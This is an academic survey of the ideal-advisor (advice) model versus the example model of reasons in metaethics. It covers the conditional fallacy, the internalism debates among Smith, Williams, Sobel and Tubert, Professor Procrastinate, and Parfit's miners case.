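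Some critics take the word "advice" literally. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) argues that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and that in real life they take advice only from other people. It suggests that a theory that took advice seriously would have to reflect this, and would lead towards some version of externalism. Smith's claim, however, is about what it is for someone to have a reason, and the squash player can have a reason to leave whether or not anyone is available to tell him. The objection would be serious only if the advice model were a theory of how people come to know their reasons. It does show that the model offers little practical help on its own, since people still have to work out what their idealized selves would want for them from what they already know, or ask someone better informed.

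The difference between what A+ wants A to do and what A+ wants A to want can also matter, though less often. A+ might want A to want to win a marathon because the desire would get A out running every morning, even though winning would do nothing for him. It would be odd to conclude that winning is part of A's good.

Insomnia raises the opposite problem. Sleep would be good for someone who has been awake for hours, but wanting to sleep may be keeping him awake. His idealized self would want him to sleep and also want him to stop wanting to. Railton's addition of "to seek" doesn't help much, because trying to fall asleep can be just as counterproductive. In discussing Lonnie, however, Railton allows that A+ may want only that A act in a way that *would* satisfy the right desire. The insomniac could do this by getting up and reading something dull.

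## Reasons that disappear when a person is idealized

Some people have a reason to do something only because they are ignorant or confused. If we imagine them without the ignorance or confusion, they no longer have that reason. A theory that bases people's reasons on what their idealized selves would be motivated to do will therefore miss such reasons. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, and many of them are drawn to the advice model mainly because it seems to avoid it.

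### The conditional fallacy

The name "conditional fallacy" comes from Shope's *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Shope complained that many philosophers had made the mistake and that nobody had yet described it clearly. Most of his examples came from the theory of knowledge, but he also found it in ethics, including in Rawls's definition of "good".

The fallacy can occur whenever we analyse a fact by what would happen under some condition. On G. E. Moore's analysis of ability, for instance, people are able to do something if and only if they would succeed if they chose to. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, tests this analysis with an example from Susan Wolf. A woman attacked on a dark street is too frightened even to consider screaming. If she chose to scream, she would, so Moore's analysis implies that she is able to. In fact she is unable to scream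 because she is too terrified to choose to. The analysis gets her case wrong because supposing that she makes the choice also removes the terror that is stopping her.

The example model analyses "A has a reason to φ" as "if A were ideal, A would be motivated to φ", but making A ideal may change the facts that gave A the reason. Johnson, who defended the example model in 1997, wrote in a 1999 article that the conditional fallacy consists of overlooking "dependencies" between the fact we are analysing and the two halves of the conditional (quoted in Hyun 2015, *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*).

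The example model wrongly implies that the squash player has a reason to cross the court, because crossing would be safe for A+, and that the cinema-goer has no reason to look up the film times, because A+ already knows them.

One response is to stop using conditionals about what a person would want. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, finds Rawls's and Brandt's definitions unsatisfactory mainly because they include such conditionals, and he looks for an approach without them. Advice theorists keep the conditional but change what A+'s desire is about. Separating the ways in which a reason can depend on not being ideal helps show how much this change achieves.

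### Reasons that come from a defect

In one of Johnson's cases, a deluded person has a reason to see a psychiatrist. Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts on the radio. He has an excellent reason to get help, but his idealized self, A+, has no delusions to treat. On the example model, the man therefore has no reason to see a psychiatrist. On the advice model he does, because A+ knows about the delusion and wants him to have it treated.

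Defenders of the example model can't count the delusion among the man's circumstances, as they do with the squash player's temper, because a delusion is a false belief and A+ by definition has none. They do better if the delusion comes and goes. On a lucid day the man could be fully rational, know that the delusion will return, and make an appointment. But the example model then implies that he has a reason to make one only on his lucid days, and he surely has the same reason on his delusional days, when he needs the appointment more.

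They could also say that A+ keeps the man's symptoms and loses only his false beliefs. If the man hears voices from the radio, A+ might hear them too, realize that they aren't real, and want to see a psychiatrist about them. This is a good reply for people whose delusions come from strange experiences. But if the false belief is the only problem, A+ has nothing to see a psychiatrist about.

### Reasons to gain what the idealized self already has

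Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if A has it and A+ lacks it. The obvious example is a reason to get information, which A may need but A+ already has. Tubert points out that someone who reasons badly can also have a reason to become more rational, while A+ has no room for improvement. Experience can work the same way. Sobel imagines a food with a "singular taste" that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. A person who hasn't tried it has a reason to, but A+ has already tasted it and so has no such reason.

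The advice model handles these cases as it handles the film times. A+ can want A to take a logic course or try the food without wanting to do either himself.

The example model might do nearly as well as the advice model if A+ knew less. Robertson asks why an ideal advisor has to be fully informed. If A should go to the library to find something out, the advisor may only need to know that A lacks the information, and could lack it too. Similarly, on the example model, an A+ who knows that he doesn't know the film times, and that he'll be annoyed if he misses the start, would look them up.

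Robertson uses this to defend Williams. She thinks the fully informed version of the example model, which she calls "naïve subjectivism", commits the conditional fallacy, but that Williams doesn't hold this view. He requires only sound deliberation, and people can deliberate soundly about visiting a library without knowing what is in the books.

It is harder to say which facts A+ should lack. In Williams's example, a man has a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. He has a reason not to drink it, and the example model gets this result only if A+ knows it is petrol. But the man also has a reason to check what is in the glass, and an A+ who already knows has no motive to check. The man has both reasons at once, so the example model would need one A+ who knows about the petrol and another who doesn't. On the advice model, a single well-informed A+ can want the man both to check the glass and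 not to drink from it.

Limiting A+'s rationality also works up to a point. Someone who is hopeless at probability may reason well about whether to take a statistics course. He can see that he keeps losing money on bad bets and that the course would help, so even a version of him who is rational only about this decision would enrol. The restriction stops working when the defect affects a person's reasoning about the remedy, as it does for the deluded man.

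There may be a further reason not to make A+ omniscient. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that, with certain provisos, people can't rationally deliberate about whether to do something if they have already predicted whether they will do it. An omniscient agent would always have made the prediction. Baker concludes that there couldn't be a fully rational omniscient agent, and that theories which explain reasons by the choices of such an agent must fail. If he is right, this is a problem for the fully informed version of the example model, on which A+ has to decide what to do in A's place. The advice model seems less vulnerable, because A+ only has to want A to do something, and people can want something to happen even when they know whether it will. A woman may want her brother to stop smoking even though she knows he won't.

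### Reasons that vanish on reflection

Sobel also describes "superfragile" reasons, which people can't have and be motivated by at the same time. He suggests that the singular taste might provide one, but Robertson disagrees. People can know that a food has a singular taste and that they have never tried it. This could easily persuade them to try it, and they would still have the reason as they lifted the fork.

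Suppose a man loves surprise parties and hates every other kind, and his friends are hiding in the next room to surprise him. He has a reason to go in, but he would lose it if he learned what it was, because the party would no longer surprise him. His idealized self, A+, knows about the party and so has no wish to go in. On the example model, the man therefore has no reason to go in. On the advice model he does have a reason, because A+ can want him to walk in unsuspecting.

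Sobel thinks that superfragile reasons refute Williams, since no single version of the person both has the reason and is motivated by it. Robertson replies that Williams doesn't need there to be one. Let P be "this consideration gives A a reason to φ" and Q be "A, deliberating soundly, φs because of this consideration". On her reading, Williams claims that if P is true then Q is possible:

P → ◇Q.

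Sobel's point is that P and Q can't both be true in the same situation:

¬◇(P & Q).

These two claims are consistent. Robertson compares them with some philosophers' belief that a carpenter who made a table could have used one different nail and still have made the same table. The table couldn't have been made both ways, but that doesn't mean it couldn't have been made the other way.

Robertson is right about the logic, but the surprise party case is still awkward for Williams. If the man knows about the party and reasons soundly from the motives he has, he won't go in because of it, so Q is impossible whether or not he would still have the reason. A defender of Williams could reply that the man might learn only that he will be glad if he goes in. He could then soundly conclude that he should go in, without spoiling the surprise, but he would be moved by a vaguer consideration than the party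 itself.

This sort of partial information doesn't help with Robertson's own case. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain if taken by anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Intuitively, Emma has a reason to take the pill. But any version of her who deliberates soundly, even just about this one question, would refuse it. The example model therefore wrongly implies that she has no reason to take it, however modest the idealization, and so does Williams's test. The advice model correctly implies that she has a reason, because A+ can want Emma to take the pill while refusing to take it.

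Robertson admits that the case is contrived and isn't sure that it is the counterexample it appears to be. Perhaps someone who can't deliberate soundly about anything doesn't have reasons for action, any more than Smith's hungry cat does. We could still say that the pill would be good for Emma and that her friends have a reason to give it to her.

This is a fair reply to the case as it stands, but we can make Emma's condition milder. Suppose she reasons well about everything except medicine, and the pill hurts only people who can reason soundly about medicine. She is then clearly capable of having reasons, and surely has one to take the pill. The example works even though no such pill exists, because Williams intends his claim to hold in every possible case.

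### Whether the advice model escapes

The advice model gives the right verdict in these cases because only A+ becomes ideal. A still has his delusion or ignorance, and A+ forms desires with that in mind. But the model contains a conditional, because A+'s desires are the ones A would have if A were ideal. The fallacy could therefore return if idealization distorted those desires. It could also return if A's reasons depended on how A would respond to hearing the advice.

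As Hyun explains it, Kate Manne's version of internalism holds that A has a reason to φ only if A would end up at least somewhat motivated to φ after an ideal advisor had reasoned with A about what to do. The advisor is a flesh-and-blood human being who has all the relevant information and is as rational as any human could be. The advisor is also wise, virtuous and well suited to getting through to A.

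Hyun's counterexample is Mrs. Prideful, who can't bear the thought that anyone might be more rational than she is. Whenever she realizes she is dealing with someone far more rational, she gets so depressed that she loses all her ordinary concerns. No actual person is far more rational than she is, so she lives a normal life. One day she is famished, and she obviously has a reason to eat a snack. But if an ideal advisor reasoned with her about it, she would no longer care about food, so on Manne's view she has no reason to eat.

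In a second case, Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without company, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She hasn't spoken to anybody for a long time, and an old school friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call the friend. After a conversation with an ideal advisor, however, she couldn't stand any more company and would no longer have that reason.

Manne's general strategy for such problems is to consider shorter conversations. By the end of a full conversation, the man with the petrol would know what was in the glass and wouldn't want to check. But the advisor could simply tell him that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks and ask whether he would like to know more. He would then want to check. Hyun accepts this reply for the petrol case but denies that it helps with his own cases, because even the shortest conversation would exhaust Ms. Introvert,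 and Mrs. Prideful would become depressed at once.

Manne's better reply about Mrs. Prideful is that the advisor can be tactful. As Hyun first describes her, she breaks down only when she realizes how rational the other person is. A tactful advisor could mention that there is soup in the fridge and say nothing else. Hyun later stipulates that Mrs. Prideful becomes depressed as soon as she talks to anyone more rational, but it is hard to see how her pride could suffer from something she hasn't noticed.

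Tact won't help Ms. Introvert, since any conversation would relieve her loneliness. Manne could ask instead what Ms. Introvert would be motivated to do if she had learned what the advisor had to tell her but was still lonely. This gives the right answer but somewhat weakens Manne's larger project of explaining reasons through the practice of reasoning with people. Hyun suggests explaining the practice through reasons instead, so that to reason with someone is to help them recognize considerations as reasons. This is more plausible here, because Ms. Introvert has a reason to call her friend whether or not anyone ever discusses it with her. Manne also accepts that a callous husband who beats his wife may have no reason to change. Rejecting Manne's internalism lets us say that he does, which Hyun welcomes.

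Smith's version of the advice model handles both women's cases. A+ can want Mrs. Prideful to eat and Ms. Introvert to pick up the phone without telling either of them. These cases, like that of the man who won't apologize if he is told to, support leaving conversation out of the model.

Distorted desires are a more serious problem. Deliberative accounts, such as Williams's, explain a person's reasons by sound deliberation from that person's own motives. Some of their defenders argue that advice theories are prone to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. Suppose that complete and vivid knowledge of the world's suffering would leave a man numb. His A+ doesn't care about anything, and so doesn't want him to have lunch or visit his friends. The actual man is cheerful and hungry, and he plainly has a reason to do both. But on the advice model he has neither reason, because idealization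 has removed the concerns A+ would need to want anything for him. Railton had a similar worry, that A+ might be unable to set aside his own desires.

Smith could reply that a numb A+ isn't fully rational, but he would then have to show that rationality requires particular concerns. It is simpler to have A+ take A's basic concerns as given, as Tubert does with cravings. A+ would then want the man to have lunch because the man is hungry and likes eating. The critics expect this response and argue that advice theories can avoid the error only by accepting the basic motivation for deliberative accounts, and that they therefore neither depart substantially from those accounts nor substantially improve on them.

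The advice model is probably not much of a departure from Williams's view. If A+, the idealized version of A, reasons from A's own concerns to what A should do, this is very close to Williams's sound deliberative route. Williams's test works well for people whose only problem is a missing fact, but the advice model is an improvement because it allows one person to do the reasoning and another to act. Tubert keeps the advisor because a person's actual capacities can prevent them from deliberating soundly. Emma needs an advisor for this reason, and so does the deluded man, whose case is much less exotic.

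An advisor who allows for A's failings may make too many concessions to them. Southwood calls this the "concessional fallacy", in which a theory gives the wrong verdict because its hypothetical situation resembles the actual one in ways that it shouldn't. His example concerns contractualism, the view that morality depends on what people would agree to under special conditions. Suppose that affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, and that almost none of them do. Ideal people choosing rules for themselves in our circumstances might agree on a smaller share, because they know the larger one won't be paid. But our unwillingness to give shouldn't reduce what we owe.

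Southwood thinks that Smith's advice model avoids this version of the problem, because A+ can want A to give the full share even if A+ knows that A won't. But if A+ can want A to do things that A won't do, why doesn't A+ want the squash player to cross the court and calmly shake hands?

In defending contractualism, Southwood distinguishes people who won't do something from people who wouldn't do it even if they agreed to, which suggests an answer. A rich man who keeps his money could give it away by deciding to. The player can decide to cross the court, but he can't make himself stay calm by deciding to, so A+ has to treat the risk of violence as fixed. Some cases fall in between, such as a man who signs up every January to give away a tenth of his income and cancels every March. A+ might reasonably prefer that he pledge a smaller amount and keep paying it.

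## Whether an ideal self's advice can move the person it is for

On the advice model, the deluded man can have a reason to see a psychiatrist even if neither he nor his idealized self, A+, wants to see one. This is awkward for internalists, who want reasons to connect with motivation. Johnson argues that advice theorists have lost this connection and can restore it only by returning to the example model.

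### Johnson's dilemma

A football fan may desperately want the striker to shoot. This doesn't give the fan a motive to shoot, since he is in the stands, and it doesn't give the striker one either. A+'s desires about A are similar. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson calls them "advising" desires. If A+ has one, he says, this "does not imply that anyone at all desires to do those things". His argument has six steps:

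1. A has a reason to φ only if it could motivate A, or a rational version of A, to φ.
2. On the advice model, A has a reason to φ if A+ wants A to φ.
3. A+ can want A to φ even when nothing could motivate A or A+ to φ.
4. So the advice model, as it stands, allows reasons that internalists should reject.
5. To exclude them, advice theorists would have to add that A would be motivated to φ if A were rational.
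6. But this is what the example model says.

Sobel rejects the requirement in step 1 that reasons be able to motivate. Smith and Tubert deny step 3, because they think A+'s desires do connect with what could motivate A. Eric Wiland objects to the use of an imaginary advisor in step 2, since real people take advice only from each other.

In a 1999 article, Johnson added that when internalists amend their theories to avoid the conditional fallacy, the resulting reasons don't connect properly with possible explanations of action. An internalist could reply that one action fits many descriptions. By visiting a psychiatrist, the deluded man is also looking after his health, and A+ would be motivated to look after his own. But this reply makes the connection too easy. Drinking petrol can be described as "having a drink", which A+ might well want to do, but nobody has a reason to drink petrol.

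Asking whether the advice model counts as "internalism" doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Smith with Williams and Korsgaard as internalists who tie reasons to people's motivation in special circumstances, but it also warns that some views of this kind are too weak to be interesting.

Finlay's reading of Williams gives Johnson's requirement better support. On this reading, to believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The man's delusion wouldn't explain anything he did if he deliberated soundly, so it couldn't be a reason for him to see a psychiatrist. But most people would readily say that it is one, and this counts against the definition at least as much as against the advice model.

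### Smith's appeal to coherence

Smith can reply to Johnson that A+'s desire can move A through A's beliefs. Smith thinks that if A believes A+ wants him to φ but has no desire to φ, A is irrational by A's own standards. A coherent A who believes this would therefore want to φ, even though A+ has no wish to φ himself.

Smith can't say that the belief alone moves A. As Strandberg explains, Smith's book *The Moral Problem* concerns three claims that are each plausible but seem incompatible: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgments motivate people, and beliefs can't motivate by themselves. Smith's solution is that rational people who have the belief also acquire a matching desire, which moves them.

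Suppose the squash player realizes that A+ wants him to leave. If his desires cohere with this belief, he will want to leave, and this desire can lead him to do so even while he is still enraged. The example model depends on what he would do if he were fully rational, whereas Smith needs him to avoid only one failure of rationality. So Smith can restore a connection with motivation without adopting the example model.

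This reply still leaves a gap, because Smith connects motivation with *believing* that one has a reason, while Johnson's requirement is about having one. The deluded man has a reason to see a psychiatrist but doesn't believe he does. Smith can say that if the man came to believe it, and was coherent, he would want to go. This answer works for any reason that people can discover without losing it, but not for the man whose friends have planned a surprise party, because he loses his reason to walk in when he learns what it is.

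Russ Shafer-Landau doubts that Smith has found any irrationality. A woman might believe that her fully rational self would want her to learn to swim, yet have no desire to learn. She isn't contradicting herself, since her belief is about what she would want under different conditions. She needn't be failing to pursue her own ends either, because learning to swim may not serve any desire she now has.

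Her belief could also be false. If Owen Wingrave's family wrongly convinced him that his rational self would want him to join the army, he might still have no desire to enlist, which would be fortunate. Smith can accept this. Owen's attitudes don't fit together, but he can resolve the conflict by giving up the belief instead of acquiring the desire.

Shafer-Landau concedes that people like this fail to live up to their own standards of rationality. He distinguishes a weak form of irrationality, acting against a reason, from a strong form, acting against the best reasons, and thinks Smith has established only the weak form. That may be a problem for Smith's theory of morality, but it matters less in a reply to Johnson, who requires only that reasons be able to motivate people, not that people always act on them.

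In *The incoherence argument*, Smith (2001) responds to Shafer-Landau by comparing three people who all believe that their fully rational selves would want them to φ. One wants to φ, another is indifferent, and the third is averse to it. Whether or not their belief is true, the person who wants to φ has the most coherent attitudes. Smith thinks the other two are irrational in the same way as people who don't draw the conclusions their beliefs support. For example, someone who believes that all of today's trains are cancelled, and sees that this implies the 9.15 isn't running, shouldn't be undecided about whether it will arrive, let alone expect it to.

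Smith defends what he calls the practicality requirement, that people with moral beliefs are either motivated accordingly or practically irrational. The comparison supports this only up to a point. The indifferent person could be more coherent than he is, but that doesn't make him incoherent. Desires also differ from beliefs. Anyone who believes that the trains are cancelled has evidence that the 9.15 isn't running, but it is less clear what a belief about one's rational self is evidence for. On Smith's theory, it is evidence that φing is desirable, so it would be strange to have no desire to φ. But this answer uses his theory of reasons to support the claim about coherence.

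*Swimming Upstream*, a paper on Smith's account of reasons, distinguishes the normativity of reasons from the normativity of rationality. It argues that Smith fails to explain reasons in terms of what a fully rational self would want, and that without this explanation, his argument that judgments about reasons motivate rational people is unconvincing. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) also rejects Smith's claim that we have reason to do what we would desire if we were fully rational, and argues that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails.

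These criticisms are more damaging in a debate with Copp than in one with Johnson. Johnson also explains reasons by what people would be like if they were rational, so Smith can take some explanation of this kind for granted when replying to Johnson. Against someone who rejects all such explanations, Smith needs an independent argument that the indifferent person is incoherent.

### Whether anyone can know what A+ would advise

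On Smith's account, A+'s desire can motivate A only if A has some idea of what A+ wants. In *Good advice and rational action*, Wiland denies that people can know this. He also holds that advice comes only from other people, that Smith misdescribes what it is to accept advice, and that taking advice seriously pushes us towards externalism.

Suppose Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, asks a pharmacist what to do, and she tells him to drink clear fluids. Her advice comes from her knowledge of medicine, not from Lonnie's own deliberation. If reasons come from good advice of this kind, they need not connect with what the person already cares about. The pharmacist's advice does connect, because Lonnie wants to feel better. But a good advisor might also tell a callous man to be kinder to his wife even though nothing he cares about supports it.

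Wiland says that people's dependence on one another for advice may or may not support internalism. That depends on what a good advisor would say, which we can't know unless we are fully rational ourselves. This conclusion is weaker than externalism. If nobody knows what good advice contains, nobody knows whether it always connects with the motives of the person who receives it.

People can also have some idea of what A+ would want. The cinema-goer doesn't know when the film starts, but he can be confident that A+ would want him to find out. The squash player doesn't need to become fully rational to realize that A+ wouldn't want him to injure anyone. Wiland is right that people often need others to tell them what they have reason to do. But the pharmacist can help Lonnie by giving him a true belief about what A+ would want, and Smith's account can then explain how Lonnie comes to want it.

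Wiland later gave a harder case for Smith, which Tubert also discusses. A couple who want to improve their sex life see a therapist, who tells them to abstain. She expects the prohibition to make sex exciting again, and it does. The couple believe they should abstain, but they have no desire to. On Smith's view they are irrational, yet they seem to be doing very well.

Tubert replies that the therapist isn't giving advice in the relevant sense. She is treating the couple by manipulating them, which is the same sort of thing as attaching strings to their limbs and moving them like puppets. On Tubert's account, A+'s desires about A are ones A+ would express in sincere advice to the rational part of A. Smith could also say that the couple are wrong about what the therapist wants. Their attitudes don't fit together, but this happens to work out well for them, as irrationality sometimes does.

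### Sobel's case for giving up the connection

Sobel agrees with Johnson that advice doesn't guarantee motivation. But whereas Johnson keeps the requirement that reasons be able to motivate and prefers the example model, Sobel thinks the advice model is clearly better and that we should therefore drop the requirement.

He asks whose action a reason is supposed to be able to explain. It can't always be A's action in the actual world, because A may lack the information that leads A+ to recommend φing. It can't always be A+'s either, because A+ only has to recommend φing and may have no motive to φ himself. So on the advice model, a consideration can be a reason for A to φ without being able to explain why either of them φs.

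Sobel still defends subjectivism, the view that A's own motives *make it true* that A has a reason. The cinema-goer has a reason to check the times because he wants to see the film, and this explanation doesn't require the reason to motivate A+. Robertson disagrees with Sobel about internalism but agrees that the spirit of Williams's discussion is subjectivist. If they are right, Sobel rejects Williams's official requirement while keeping much of what was attractive about it.

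Sobel also separates having a reason from acting rationally. Suppose a woman walks past a pawnshop that has her stolen ring in the window, but she is looking the other way. She has a reason to go in, even if she finds out only years later, but it isn't irrational of her to walk on. What it is rational for people to do, unlike what they have reason to do, depends on the information they have or could reasonably be expected to get. Sobel allows that the considerations that make an action rational may have to be ones the person could act on. This may be why the requirement seems plausible for reasons as well.

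A defender of the advice model might worry that Sobel gives up too much. Railton, in a passage Sobel quotes, says it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good might not engage him at all. Sobel finds this compelling, and subjectivism partly meets the concern, since the ring would matter to the woman as soon as she saw it. But Sobel has to accept that some reasons, as with the surprise party, can't engage the person who has them while they are still reasons.

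### Tubert's defence

Tubert tries to keep both the advisor and the connection with motivation. Her A+ takes A's capacities and basic desires, such as cravings, as given. A+ only has to deliberate soundly about what is relevant to the matter, and doesn't have to be fully rational.

Tubert answers Johnson that motivation now has a place in the model, because A+ must start from A's own basic desires. The desire to get to the beach, for instance, could lead someone to take the number 5 bus. Johnson might object that A+ also considers the weather, which doesn't motivate anybody. But Tubert adds that A+ must consider which reasons A can act on.

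She develops this point against Pettit and Smith, who think the advice model allows for both internal and external reasons. On their view, a reason to φ is internal if A can recognize and respond to the fact that A+ wants A to φ, and external if A can't.

Tubert replies that A+ wouldn't want A to φ in the external cases. A+ might at first be inclined to advise A to φ, but would withdraw the advice on realizing that A couldn't respond to the considerations in favour of φ-ing, just as A+ takes account of the squash player's temper. We wouldn't advise a friend who is late for work to spread her wings and fly there. Williams similarly says that advice has to offer people something they could decide to do. Tubert concludes that an advisor who properly considers A's psychology can give A only internal reasons.

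Tubert answers Sobel with a more precise version of the requirement that reasons be able to explain action. On her version, nothing is a reason for A to φ unless it could move him to φ while his circumstances, basic desires and capacities stayed as they are. If he would φ only after radical brain surgery, that doesn't count. She thinks this helps capture Donald Davidson's idea that reasons are also causes of what people do.

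Sobel had already considered a similar requirement that didn't mention sound deliberation. He objected that anyone who prefers it must "champion a connection between good reasons and bad deliberation". The objection is fair against a theory that relies on the same person to deliberate soundly and to act. On Tubert's account, A+ deliberates soundly, and A only has to be able to act for the reason A+ identifies.

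In the milder version of Emma's case, she reasons badly only about medicine. A version of her who reasoned soundly about the pill would refuse it, but Emma as she is might well take it because it will cure her. On Tubert's account, the fact that the pill will cure her can be a reason for her to take it, since A+ wants her to take it and she is able to act for that reason. Tubert can therefore connect reasons with motivation without turning the advice model back into the example model.

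A difficulty for her account is that people can be able to do something without being able to do it for the right reason. Suppose a man is very lonely but thinks he doesn't need other people, and no evidence will persuade him otherwise. A colleague invites him to a party. He could easily go, perhaps for the free food. A+ knows how lonely he is and for that reason wants him to go. A+ can sensibly advise him to go to the party, unlike flying to work. So the man's loneliness seems to give him a reason to go, although it could never be the reason *for which* he goes.

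Tubert's requirement implies that the lonely man's loneliness isn't a reason for him. She says explicitly that considerations a person couldn't recognize and respond to in his circumstances aren't reasons, and she doubts that there are clear counterexamples. A friend might be able to persuade the man by telling him that he will enjoy the conversation, and this could be a reason for him even if his loneliness isn't. But someone who knew him well would surely say that he should go because he is lonely. Tubert's position is easier to defend if she claims only that reasons on the advice model always depend on the concerns of the person who has them. The man's loneliness meets this condition, because he would be happier with some company.

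### What each side would have to show

To prove that the advice model collapses, Johnson would have to show that people can respond to a reason only if they are rational about the matter at hand. He can say this about some of the difficult cases. Suppose the deluded man agrees to see a psychiatrist after his sister points out that nobody else can hear the broadcasts. Perhaps he is briefly rational about his delusion, and the example model could use this version of him. Emma is a harder case, because she would take the pill only if she *weren't* rational about it.

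Smith needs a reason, independent of his own account of reasons, to think that people are incoherent when they don't want what they believe their rational selves would want for them. Otherwise he will convince only people who already accept something like that account. Looking back on *The Moral Problem*, Smith says that he has changed his views in several ways but is still convinced that the solution lies in a similar theory of value.

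Wiland's argument establishes externalism only if some good advice doesn't depend at all on the motives of the person who receives it. The obvious example is advising a dictator not to order a genocide, which any decent person would do whatever the dictator wanted. Internalists can reply that the dictator's rational self would want him not to order it, as Smith thinks, or that he has no reason to stop but everyone else has a reason to stop him. Wiland would need to show that both replies are wrong, which doesn't follow from the fact that people take advice only from others.

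Sobel needs a clear case of a reason that couldn't move the person who has it, and the lonely man seems to provide one. Tubert could say that the party would be good for the man but that his loneliness gives him no reason to go. Robertson suggests something similar about Emma, but the suggestion is less convincing for the lonely man, who acts for reasons all day and is mistaken only about how much he needs company.

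## What the ideal self must know and care about to advise well

An idealized self, A+, has to take some facts about the actual person, A, as given before he can want anything for A, and philosophers disagree about which facts. A+ also has to wish A well, but nothing in the idea of full information and sound reasoning guarantees that he will.

### Professor Procrastinate

A+ has to allow for the squash player's temper because the player can't stay calm just by deciding to. It is harder to say what A+ should want for people who could do the right thing but won't. The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986 and which goes back to a 1978 article by Holly Smith. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before her job talk.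 If he agrees and writes the review, she will get a first-rate job. If he declines, she will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he agrees and doesn't write it, she will get no job. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0.

The professor is able to write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, whatever he intends today. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists think he should decline, because accepting would actually lead to 0 and declining to 5. More precisely:

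- Possibilism: A ought to φ if and only if A can φ and φ-ing is part of the best series of acts that A can perform over the rest of his life.
- Actualism: A ought to φ if and only if A can φ and what would happen if he did is better than what would happen if he did anything else instead.

These are views about obligation, but the same question arises for A+'s desires. A+ wants the professor to accept and write the review, since nothing else is worth 10, but we can't infer from this whether A+ wants him to accept.

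Asking what the professor is able to do doesn't settle the matter, because actualists and possibilists can still disagree about which kind of ability matters. Holly Smith considered a generous account of ability and a strict one. On the generous account, people can do something later if there is a series of steps leading to it, each of which they will be able to take when the time comes. On the strict account, they can do it only if they would do it given that they wanted to now. The professor can write the review on the generous account but not on the strict one. If the squash player's rage overpowers him when he gets close, he can't calmly shake hands on either account. So A+ has to allow for the player's temper whichever account is relevant, but has to allow for the professor's laziness only if it is the strict one.

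Possibilism has an alarming consequence when the stakes are higher. Suppose accepting and not writing the review would be worth −1,000. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, because accepting and writing the review is still his best series of acts. Possibilists reply that obligations can be conditional. The professor ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline. A+'s desires can have the same structure, just as a woman may want her brother to quit smoking and also want him, if he won't, to smoke outside. But the professor has to answer the student today and isn't going to write the review, so the desire that bears on his answer is A+'s conditional desire that he decline.

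A friend who knew the professor well would also tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, thinks this proves little because good advice can be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. Feldman is right about spoken advice, as the man who won't apologize if he is told to also shows. But we would *want* the child to turn right, whatever we said to him. The professor's friend, by contrast, would hope that he declined even if she could only watch him write his answer. On the advice model, then, the professor's case favours actualism, and the child's case doesn't support possibilism.

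The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a chore by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter partly answer this by holding that he ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review, although he can't do both. In a passage that appears in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline and would have done everything he ought to. When he declines, we can still criticize him for not accepting and writing it. Holly Smith thought that a theory shouldn't impose obligations that people can't jointly fulfil, and she framed her own version of actualism to avoid this.

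Jackson and Pargetter also distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to compare, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) emphasizes this distinction. It is useful for A+ because a good advisor will consider options besides "accept" and "decline". The professor might accept and ask a colleague to sit with him on Thursday until he has finished. If that would work, A+ should prefer it to declining, just as the woman who has taken a sleeping pill does well to hand over her keys.

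The professor may also be less predictable than the story assumes. If he has a chance q of writing the review, accepting is worth 10q, which exceeds 5 only when q is above one half. Most of the literature assumes there is a fact about what he would freely do. *Probabilism* instead treats the future as open and defends an alternative to both actualism and possibilism.

Actualism is especially plausible when only A's own good is at stake. Christopher Woodard describes a woman who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket she would stay at home and waste the money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that she would stay at home is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman replies that what matters is what she can control, and she can control whether she boards. This might be a good reply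 if she had promised to visit a friend and was looking for an excuse. But an A+ who is concerned only with her good has no reason to want her to waste her money.

### The miners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also start well and then go wrong through ignorance, which raises a different problem for an advisor who knows everything.

In a case that Derek Parfit made famous, ten miners are together in either the east shaft or the west shaft, and floodwater is rising. A has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If he blocks the one with the miners in it, all ten will live, but if he blocks the other, all ten will drown. If he blocks neither, the water will divide between the shafts and only one miner will drown. As far as A can tell, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

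| | Saved if miners are east | Saved if miners are west | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block east | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block west | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Surely A should block neither shaft. Blocking one would be justified only if he were more than 90% confident that the miners were in it, because only then would the expected number of miners saved be more than 9. But A+ knows that the miners are in the west shaft, so if he simply wants A to do whatever will turn out best, he wants A to block that shaft. Blocking neither is the only option that A+ would reject wherever the miners were.

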